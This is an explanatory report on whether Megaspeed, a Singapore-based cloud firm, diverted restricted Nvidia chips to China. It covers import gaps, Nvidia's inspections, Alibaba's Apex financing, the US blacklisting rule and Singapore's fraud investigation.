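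Bloomberg's method cannot show where the missing chips were, and Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty in its smuggling estimate by assuming that between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Where the chips went matters well beyond Megaspeed because the company accounts for nearly 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of chips that prosecutors or journalists have described as diverted or missing.

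C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, was more cautious. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It discusses Megaspeed separately, as a case of opaque ownership. However, smugglers often mislabel their shipments, so a diversion could easily go undetected in trade data.

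### Could the known data centers hold the chips?

A data center's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run, which allows a rough check on these numbers. An eight-chip H100 or H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A GB300 rack with 72 chips draws about 135 kilowatts, or roughly 1.9 kilowatts per chip. These figures cover only the machines, not cooling.

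| Chips | Number | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued by Nvidia, mostly older types | 86,000 | About 115 MW |
| Not catalogued, probably mostly Blackwells | 50,000 | About 95 MW |
| All recorded imports | 136,000 | About 210 MW |

Megaspeed's reported data center deals in Malaysia are these:

| Operator | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | 68.4 MW | Bridge later ended the contract |
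| YTL DC South | 96 MW | Agreed in May 2025 for seven years |
| Computility Technology | 100 MW | Proposed in August 2025, for delivery during 2026 |
| GDS and Brightray Science | Not reported | Leases worth $66 million and $53 million |

The Bridge figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, and the others from internal records described by The Straits Times. Bridge alone could not have run the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued. At the price YTL charged, about $1.3 million per megawatt per year, the GDS and Brightray leases would pay for about 90 MW for one year or 13 MW for seven years. Adding Bridge brings the total to roughly 80 to 160 MW, excluding any sites in Indonesia or Thailand.

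Megaspeed's sites could plausibly have run the chips Nvidia found, but probably not all 136,000 until the YTL site was ready. YTL's 96 MW is almost exactly the power the missing chips would need. That may be a coincidence. It is consistent with Megaspeed buying chips for unfinished buildings, but it doesn't show that the chips were being held for those buildings.

### Innocent explanations for the gap

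Several ordinary explanations could account for some of the missing chips:

- At least 17,544 GB300 chips reached Malaysia in November 2025, possibly after Nvidia's count. Without them, the gap falls to about 32,500.
- Megaspeed may have bought early. Cryptopolitan reports that it made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a Biden-era licensing system was due to take effect. A company racing a deadline might well buy chips before it had anywhere to install them.
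- Nvidia may not have visited every site, and Megaspeed's public account of its facilities differed from the one Nvidia gave Washington.
- Customs records could count a server twice if one subsidiary imported it into Malaysia and then sent it to another in Indonesia.
- Megaspeed may have legally sold or moved some chips to a country other than China.

In late 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said it had no clear evidence of violations. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the ministry was trying to establish whether anyone had re-exported the chips and whether they had followed the law. The investigation concerns hardware imported by Megaspeed's subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

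Storage is the most plausible of these explanations, but it is less convincing the longer the chips sat idle. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report. At GB300 prices, 32,500 chips would have cost about $1.5 billion, and customers were eager to rent them.

### Nvidia's visits and the unopened boxes

Nvidia's public statements about Megaspeed became more cautious in late 2025. In October it said a visit that week had found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November it said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". In mid-December it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. An Nvidia official also told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips stored there matched the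 number missing.

In December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded under oath to the Senate banking committee that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia's immediate partners, including Megaspeed, were not diverting them. When senators pressed him, he said that Nvidia's staff had found boxes of uninstalled chips in Malaysia and felt that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, put Megaspeed on the no-ship list after learning of this.

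If Huang's account is right, the incident must have happened by June 2025, when Nvidia stopped shipping. When Nvidia gave its reassurances in October and November, it would already have known about boxes its staff felt they could not inspect. Its staff may have opened the boxes on a later visit, but Nvidia does not seem to have said so publicly.

The boxes fit both main explanations for the gap. They are physical evidence that Megaspeed had chips in storage, which supports the innocent explanation. But a box can be empty or contain something else, and an honest company has little obvious reason to stop its supplier from looking inside a box of the supplier's own chips.

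A visit can show that particular machines were in a building on a particular day, if the visitors check serial numbers. Nvidia would also have needed a complete list of what its partners had shipped to show that nothing had gone missing. Such a list is hard to compile because Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers. Machines can also move after an inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes smugglers removing chips from servers after inspectors had left. It also reports an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits, then shipped the chips elsewhere.

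On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are, and it now plans to rely less on visits.

### The chip census

On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed's chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, announced that the company had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance with export controls. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) quoted his statement. Megaspeed also said it had cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

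No result seems to be public as of early December. The job is large but manageable. If the older chips are in eight-chip servers and the Blackwells are in 72-chip racks, 136,000 chips would be in about 11,000 machines, each with a serial number. The law firm could compare the serial numbers with the suppliers' sales records and ask Megaspeed to explain any machine the firm couldn't find.

A new count is more useful now that the Bridge contract has ended. The operator gave Megaspeed's 68.4 MW to another cloud company, Zenplayer. If Megaspeed had been using all of that power for H100s and H200s, it would have had to move or switch off more than 50,000 chips, so even an accurate count from 2025 would not show where they are now. But Megaspeed is paying for the new count, so outsiders will have reason to doubt a favorable result unless the firm publishes its method or lets officials check the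 serial numbers.

### Restricted chips in China

Reporters have found restricted Nvidia chips in China at companies and sites linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief. Several of these companies pledged servers as collateral for loans, and their lenders' filings listed the servers' serial numbers.

Bloomberg found a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had used the rack to secure a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, had a GB200 server there, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200s. It is unclear how the rack reached China (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary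 commercial cooperation".

The New York Times then found nearly 400 servers at three companies with ties to Huang and her family, in Shanghai, Inner Mongolia and Anhui province. Reporters matched the serial numbers with records on the websites of the server makers Supermicro and Gigabyte. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). A man who appears to be Huang's husband chaired one of the companies until 2024. Some of the H200s might be legal if they arrived in 2026 under the new licensing policy, but many of the filings predate it. That policy would not explain the H100s and Blackwells, which would be legal only if someone had a license.

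This is strong evidence that restricted chips reached companies linked to Huang. It is weaker evidence against Megaspeed, because most of Megaspeed's known purchases in Malaysia came from Aivres, while Supermicro and Gigabyte made the servers found in China. Supermicro denies doing business with the companies linked to Huang.

The closest evidence of a link between Megaspeed and the Shanghai rack comes from Gigabyte. The company traced the rack to a late-2025 sale to a customer in Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack reached China. Import records show that a Gigabyte unit had supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. If Megaspeed or Speedmatrix was the buyer in Malaysia, the smuggling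 accusation would be much stronger. The sale would have taken place around the time Huang left Megaspeed or afterwards, so her past role there does not establish who bought the rack.

The quantities are also small compared with the gap in Bloomberg's count. At eight chips each, the 400 servers would have held about 3,200 chips, or 6% of the missing 50,000. TechSpot also cites a Reuters report that companies linked to Huang had pledged up to $270 million worth of AI equipment. At the prices Speedmatrix paid for its H100 and H200 servers, that would be about 8,800 chips. Even if all of them had come from Megaspeed, most of the gap would remain unexplained.

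Two other clues are harder to interpret. In a Mandarin investor presentation circulated in 2024, Megaspeed said it had built the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner "in a specific area", without saying where. Bloomberg also identified a Chinese company that shared Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisements suggest that the two businesses were closely connected, but the Shanghai company could have been hiring people to operate chips in Malaysia remotely.

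### Alibaba and Apex

Alibaba is the only major Megaspeed customer that reporters have named. By December 2025, Megaspeed was renting Nvidia chips to Alibaba at many sites in Southeast Asia. The contracts that have become public since then are with Apex, which the headquarters test would have kept from freely buying these chips itself.

The relationship began before most of the hardware arrived. Alibaba set up Apex in July 2023, at a Singapore address shared with its online shopping business, Lazada. On June 18, 2024, the month Megaspeed's large shipments started, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex. Somewhat like a mortgage lender, Apex can claim the assets if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. The agreement appears in corporate records and was still active on November 11, 2026 (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed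 financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*).

Such a pledge makes sense if Apex was paying large sums in advance. In May 2026 the research firm Culper Research alleged that Alibaba might have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Culper had a reason to make the arrangement sound alarming, because it stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. But its claim about the money is fairly well supported. AsiaOne cites Reuters' finding that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in the region.

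In its internal records, Megaspeed describes these deals as agreements to supply computing power. They include monthly service agreements worth $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip, $15 million would rent about 8,000 chips for a month. The agreement behind the two large deposits runs to March 2028. A separate project in Indonesia covers 625 systems for about $340 million.

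One entry can be matched to a particular shipment. A supplementary agreement for $1.1 billion, which The Straits Times lists among the Apex deals, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, with delivery due by February 28, 2026. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. A GB300 rack performs about 180 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic often used to train AI models, and Speedmatrix had ordered 249 of these racks from Aivres in July 2025:

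249 × 180 = 44,820

The match is exact, so Megaspeed almost certainly ordered those racks for this agreement. The racks appear to be the GB300s that reached Malaysia in November 2025, three months before the deadline. That supports the innocent explanation for this part of Bloomberg's gap, since a customer was waiting for the chips, but it makes the legal question about buying on a Chinese company's behalf harder for Megaspeed. Together with the 2,248 H200 servers that match another Apex agreement, the racks would hold about 35,900 chips, just over a quarter of all the recorded imports.

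Apex's role also makes some kinds of smuggling less likely, because a customer that had paid billions of dollars in advance would probably notice if Megaspeed secretly sold the promised machines to someone in China. This doesn't hold if Alibaba wanted the chips in China, but no published evidence shows that it did, and the internal records do not show any hardware arriving there.

In November 2026, the US blacklisted Apex, citing a risk of diversion rather than a proven case. Alibaba responded that Apex had never diverted advanced chips covered by US export restrictions, and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). In the reported response, Alibaba denied smuggling but did not dispute that Apex rented chips from Megaspeed. Such rentals were generally legal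 until the US restricted them that same month.

The records do not identify who used the chips through Apex or show whether anyone in China connected to the machines. Alibaba could have used the chips to train its Qwen models, run Lazada's services or supply cloud customers outside China. Lazada alone would hardly need billions of dollars' worth of computing, so much of it probably went to Alibaba's own AI work or its cloud business.

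## The US investigation and blacklisting of Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, the year the company's large shipments of Nvidia hardware started. On November 23, 2026, the department put Megaspeed on the Entity List because of a risk that the company would divert chips. By early December, prosecutors had not publicly charged Megaspeed or anyone who worked there.

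### From the first inquiry to the criminal case

The Commerce and Justice departments rarely discuss open investigations, but they publicly discussed their investigation of Megaspeed on November 17, 2026, after a week of press reports about the company. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Unnamed officials told The New York Times about the two events that the departments have not confirmed.

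| Date | Event | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opens an inquiry | Both departments |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Both departments |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Both departments |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean law enforcement carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang | Both departments |
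| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the agents about the case | Unnamed officials |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed officials |
| After the June 2025 check | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Both departments, without a date |

In an end-use check, officials visit a site to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. The departments did not say what the agents found. The visit was presumably to Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, because Singaporean officers took part, but most of the company's known hardware was in Malaysia and Indonesia. The agents could question the chief executive in Singapore, but they probably could not count the chips. Cotton mentioned that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center, so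 they did see some of the hardware at some point.

Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after its staff became suspicious about unopened boxes. But investigators had asked for Nvidia's sales records a month earlier, so the company already knew that the government was looking into Megaspeed. Both the staff's suspicions and the investigation may have influenced the "no sell" decision.

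Few people outside Nvidia and the government seem to have known about the investigation. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, though the department had already been doing so for at least nine months. He also wrote that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer, but Nvidia had actually stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reported no public charges or court filings in the case as of December 1, 2026. The Justice Department has brought other chip-smuggling cases under the Trump administration, with 17 defendants in six investigations, according to the joint statement. The lack of charges against Megaspeed may mean that the evidence is weak, but much of it is also abroad and slow to collect. Alice Huang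 is now in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so prosecutors could charge her but would struggle to bring her to court.

### The email from Nvidia's lawyer

On November 9, 2026, the Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, summarizes the report roughly as follows:

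1. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case.
2. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler.
3. Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official.
4. Some officials still thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case.
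5. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved to Justice.

Agents often discuss cases with the companies involved. But these agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their superior's name, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). If prosecutors charged Megaspeed, its lawyers could presumably use the episode to argue that the inquiry had been improperly influenced. It is unclear what led Teter to write or what he and Kessler had discussed.

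Commerce says it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and followed proper procedure. The joint statement, published eight days after the Times's report, promises to correct inaccurate reporting but does not identify any. It does not mention the email or the pause, and says only that Justice took the lead after the June check. That is compatible with the Times's account, since the email and the pause also came after the check.

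YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) goes further, reporting that after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, investigators had to clear contact with the company through him, and that Commerce has not said who ordered this. YAC News is a small outlet, and unless other sources confirm its claim, it is much weaker evidence than the Times's report.

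The reported facts do not show that Nvidia asked anyone to stop the inquiry. The officials who spoke to the Times said the case moved to the Justice Department to protect it from any appearance of influence. A criminal investigation is also potentially more dangerous for Megaspeed than the Commerce Department's inquiry was. But the handover may well have delayed the case, because agents who had spent months on it had to stop.

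The US Commerce Department has investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, helped Chinese companies evade US export controls on Nvidia chips. Singapore police have also investigated the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

### Pressure to blacklist the company

Commerce did not need to wait for a criminal case before adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. Keeping the investigation secret is also a poor explanation for the delay, because Megaspeed had known about it since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive.

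The best-supported explanation is that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not want to upset China. President Trump gave this reason while defending Lutnick in November 2026 and conceded that he "might have delayed it". BIS's record is consistent with this. Before the Megaspeed rule, only two of its rules in 2026 had amended the Entity List, and both shortened it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, telling CNBC, "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes Treasury, can add a company to the blacklist by majority vote, so the other departments could in principle have outvoted Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS issues the rules, so it may have been hard in practice to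 list a company against Lutnick's wishes. It is unclear whether anyone forced a vote before November.

Congress added to the pressure from both parties:

- On November 4, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing on the risk to national security.
- After Jensen Huang resigned later that month, senior Democrats on two committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce affected the Megaspeed inquiry (Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026)).
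- In the week of November 16, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to blacklist Megaspeed, with interim restrictions in the meantime.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also challenged Commerce's handling of Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce blacklisted the company within about a week of Ricketts's proposal. The timing suggests that political pressure mattered more than any new discovery about the chips, although investigators may have unpublished evidence.

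### What the November 23 rule says

The rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, names seven companies and took effect on the day BIS filed it. The addresses and aliases below come from an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) ("US Commerce Department puts Megaspeed and six other companies on Entity List, wary of diversion of advanced chips through Southeast Asia").

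| Company | Listed under | Connection to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The company itself, also listed as 7Road International |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Customer owned by Alibaba |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Not stated |
| Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary and main importer |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Same three addresses as Speedmatrix |
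| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | One address appears to be next door to Speedmatrix's |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Also listed as 7Road International |

BIS did not explain how the companies are related. Their neighboring offices suggest, but do not prove, that MSFusion belongs to the same group. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, so PT Megaspeed International may be the group's Indonesian subsidiary, though it is listed at the group's Malaysian addresses.

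Anyone sending these companies an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, whether the item is a chip, a network switch or a spare part. The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Some goods that did not previously need a license and were already on their way under an actual order on November 23 can still be delivered without one if they arrive by December 23.

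The legal standard for blacklisting a company is much lower than in a criminal trial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained in an earlier listing that it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS listed Megaspeed on the basis of risk. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, as Bot Mutiny quotes the rule, and did not identify any diverted shipment or recipient.

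The listing therefore does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the company denies any wrongdoing. But the listing could last even if the Justice Department never brings charges, because removing a company requires a unanimous vote of the committee, so any member department can block it.

### The missing footnote

Within hours of the filing, Chris McGuire, the former US official who helped design the chip rules, wrote that it "has ZERO effect!" His argument is about one omitted footnote, and it matters because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan.

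The listing applies to items "subject to the EAR". A chip made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR only if it falls under one of the foreign direct product rules, which cover different goods, destinations and buyers. When BIS blacklists a company to stop it from getting AI chips, it usually adds a footnote that applies one of these rules to that company. It added no such footnote for Megaspeed or the other six.

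McGuire concluded that the listing "does not ban the shipment of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed", according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). He said every other Chinese company listed over access to AI chips had the footnote. He thought Commerce had either made a drafting error or deliberately weakened the rule, but did not claim to know which.

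BIS rejected this reading. A spokesman, Thomas Wackman, said it was now unlawful to export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed "even if the chips are produced outside the United States". A Commerce official added that a footnote was unnecessary because advanced computing rules already put all AI chips shipped abroad under BIS's jurisdiction.

The disagreement affects some shipments and not others. Suppose that Speedmatrix, in Malaysia, orders more hardware:

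| Shipment | Does the listing cover it without the footnote? |
|---|---|
| Servers sent from California, as Aivres did | Yes, because they are exports from the United States |
| GB300 chips sent directly from Taiwan | Yes according to BIS, no according to McGuire |
| Weaker chips sent directly from Taiwan | Possibly not |

For the GB300s, BIS has the better argument. McGuire acknowledged that the country-wide controls issued a few days earlier already required a license to send AI chips to Malaysia. BIS can require that license only if the chips are subject to the EAR, in which case a listing that covers "all items subject to the EAR" should cover them too. The same reasoning applies to Singapore and Thailand, where the other listed companies are. If Megaspeed built a data center in a country without such controls, BIS would have to rely on its claim that the advanced computing rules apply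 everywhere.

The gap is more plausible for weaker chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) raises this possibility. The advanced computing rules cover only chips above certain performance thresholds, so a weaker chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia might fall outside both those rules and the listing. The footnote would probably have covered it.

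BIS could easily end the argument by adding the footnote. The law that allowed it to list Megaspeed without public comment would presumably also allow it to amend the entry without public comment.

### What changed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia's "no sell" decision in June 2025 applied only to Nvidia. GB300 chips still reached Malaysia that November, very likely from Aivres, and they make up about 13% of Megaspeed's recorded imports. Blacklisting Megaspeed in June 2025 would probably have made that sale illegal without a license, because Aivres is an American company and had shipped its earlier servers from California.

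The license requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced on November 19 for advanced chips going to Singapore also covers Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Megaspeed therefore already needed a license for new advanced chips four days before it was listed. If BIS is right about the footnote, the listing replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. It also added a license requirement for all other items subject to the EAR.

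The listing covers the seven named companies but not their unnamed subsidiaries, which are separate companies. McGuire's argument does not address this weakness. The 50% ownership rule would extend the listing to most subsidiaries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended the rule.

Even that rule would cover only companies below Megaspeed in the chain of ownership. Tan Yong Pong owns Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company that is not among the seven. If the shell company set up a new cloud company, the listing would not automatically apply to it. The new company would still need a license for advanced chips in the five countries, but it could buy many ordinary servers and network parts without one until BIS noticed it. McGuire compares this kind of enforcement to "whack-a-mole" and prefers controls on whole countries.

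### The chips already in the data centers

The listing restricts exports, re-exports and transfers, but it does not require Megaspeed to give up or switch off any chips. Running a server that is already installed does not normally count as any of the restricted activities, so Megaspeed can probably keep using its existing hardware.

The EAR do, however, forbid people to use, store or service goods they know were exported illegally. If investigators established that Megaspeed was really headquartered in China when it bought the chips, or that it bought them on behalf of a Chinese company, anyone who handled the chips could face legal problems, even in Malaysia.

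The listing will also make the hardware harder to maintain. Unless Commerce's earlier permission for Nvidia to supply parts and replacements still applies, new deliveries would now seem to need a license under the presumption of denial. At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, Megaspeed would lose about 6,800 of its 136,000 recorded chips in the first year and about 14% of them within three years. It could slow these losses by taking parts from other machines.

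Moving the hardware is also harder. Sending servers from Malaysia to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary would be a re-export and require a license. Megaspeed could probably move its own machines to another building in Malaysia without one, but selling them to another company there would usually require a license under the November 19 rule.

This also affects Apex, which holds a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment. If Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex tried to take the servers, they would pass to another blacklisted company. Apex would probably need a license that BIS would be expected to refuse, so its claim is now worth much less.

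Data center operators may have more immediate power over the chips than BIS does. Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported on November 24 that the Malaysian government was preparing an advisory for data center operators. Renting out space and electricity is not in itself an export of American goods, so the listing does not clearly force an operator to end a contract. But an operator may decide that a blacklisted tenant is too risky, and Megaspeed would then have to find another building with enough power or leave the chips switched off.

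## Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed

Singapore police and customs officers began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, about four months before they learned that US officials were also looking into the company. They wanted to know whether anyone had lied in Singapore about where servers were going, not whether Megaspeed had broken US export controls, which Singapore does not enforce. As of early December 2026, they had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

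### What Singapore enforces

The Ministry of Home Affairs said on November 12, 2026, that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but expects companies operating there to take such controls into account in their international business. It added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around foreign controls "through fraud or dishonest practices". The ministry attaches no penalty to ignoring the expectation about foreign controls, but fraud can lead to a long prison sentence.

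Unilateral controls are those one country adopts by itself, as the United States did with AI chips. Singapore does carry out UN sanctions, and its own permit system for strategic goods might apply to some servers.

The main law in these cases is section 424B of the Penal Code, on fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. At a press conference in March 2025, home affairs minister K Shanmugam said that fraud means making false statements to induce someone to act in a way they otherwise would not have (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). A company that falsely tells Singapore customs that its servers' final destination is Malaysia has deceived Singapore's own officials, regardless of US law.

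A company can also commit this offense by deceiving a supplier. In a separate case, prosecutors had charged four people and four companies by July 2026 with offenses including lying to server makers about the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). By mid-November, the total was five people and six companies, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

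This approach leaves a good deal lawful in Singapore. Suppose a cloud company there deals in servers with H100 chips:

| What the company does | Likely position under Singapore's fraud law |
|---|---|
| Has Chinese owners or managers and does not hide it | No offense |
| Rents the chips to a Chinese customer and says so | No offense |
| Sends servers to China after declaring China as the destination | Apparently no offense, though it would break US rules without a license |
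| Declares Malaysia, knowing that the servers will go on to China | Possible fraud |
| Tells the supplier it will use the servers itself, knowing that it won't | Possible fraud |

The third case is probably rare, because a supplier that follows US law won't sell to a buyer who admits that the servers are going to China. A smuggler usually has to lie to somebody, and if that is a supplier or an official in Singapore, prosecutors there can act on the lie. In practice, the fraud law applies to much of the conduct that the US controls prohibit.

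It covers less if the supplier is part of the scheme, or if the buyer decides only later to send the servers elsewhere. It may also not cover lies told outside Singapore. For example, a false statement by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to Aivres in California might have no connection to Singapore.

### The case against Alice Huang

The investigation covered several companies and their key officers. Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip-off had led to the first arrests in the server cases and that no government had asked Singapore to act.

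According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the companies bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without selling them in Singapore. Police were investigating whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. The ministry does not give the number or value of the servers, or say how many were Megaspeed's. If Aivres shipped its servers directly from California to Malaysia rather than through Singapore, the inquiry may concern only a small part of Megaspeed's recorded imports.

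Alice Huang came under investigation because of her senior position at Megaspeed. On June 24, 2025, police interviewed her and took her passport so that she would remain available, since she was not based in Singapore. Megaspeed says she officially left the company on August 30, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). One of the company's managers said she left because she had commitments to other businesses, but that explanation looks incomplete because police had held her passport for two months by that date.

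In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers (Singapore's public prosecutor), concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offense over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is an alternative to prosecution and not a conviction. Singapore also barred her from returning. She got her passport back on February 26, after eight months, and left the same day.

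Police could not show that she was responsible for a false declaration. This finding does not amount to an exoneration, and it leaves open whether anyone made a false declaration and whether Megaspeed complied with US law.

Some US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, so its investigation has no bearing on that claim. The Straits Times reported that two sources told Reuters she was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing rejects them.

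Her statements to the police about her role are not public. Her role matters to the fraud inquiry because someone who ran Megaspeed is more likely to have known what it was declaring than someone who only represented it at dinners. The ministry says it has handled other cases similarly but gives no examples, so it is hard to judge whether a warning was lenient.

The entry ban may also make the rest of the inquiry harder, since police can no longer easily question Huang, one of the people who knew Megaspeed best. By February 2026 the US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of the company. The ministry mentions no US request to keep Huang in Singapore, and US prosecutors had not publicly charged her.

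Megaspeed remains under investigation, as do six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since February 2025. The ministry has not named them, but their absence fits the same manager's remark that most of Megaspeed's directors lived in China.

### Evidence in other countries

Shanmugam described the basic difficulty in March 2025, when he told reporters that "we have no visibility beyond our borders". To convict someone over a false destination, prosecutors would probably have to prove roughly the following:

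| What prosecutors would need to prove | Where the evidence probably is |
|---|---|
| What the company said about the destination or the user | Customs papers in Singapore, and the suppliers' order forms and emails, many of them in the US |
| Where the servers really went | Customs and data center records in Malaysia, and records in any later destination |
| That the person knew the statement was false | Company messages and contracts, and witnesses who are mostly abroad |

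Reporters have already matched the serial numbers of servers found at Huang-linked companies in China with manufacturers' online records. A manufacturer should also know who first bought each machine. If police in Singapore had a list of those buyers, they could check it for companies they were investigating, then compare the sales with the customs declarations. Without it, they know only that a server left for Malaysia and that a similar one later turned up in Shanghai, which isn't enough for a criminal trial.

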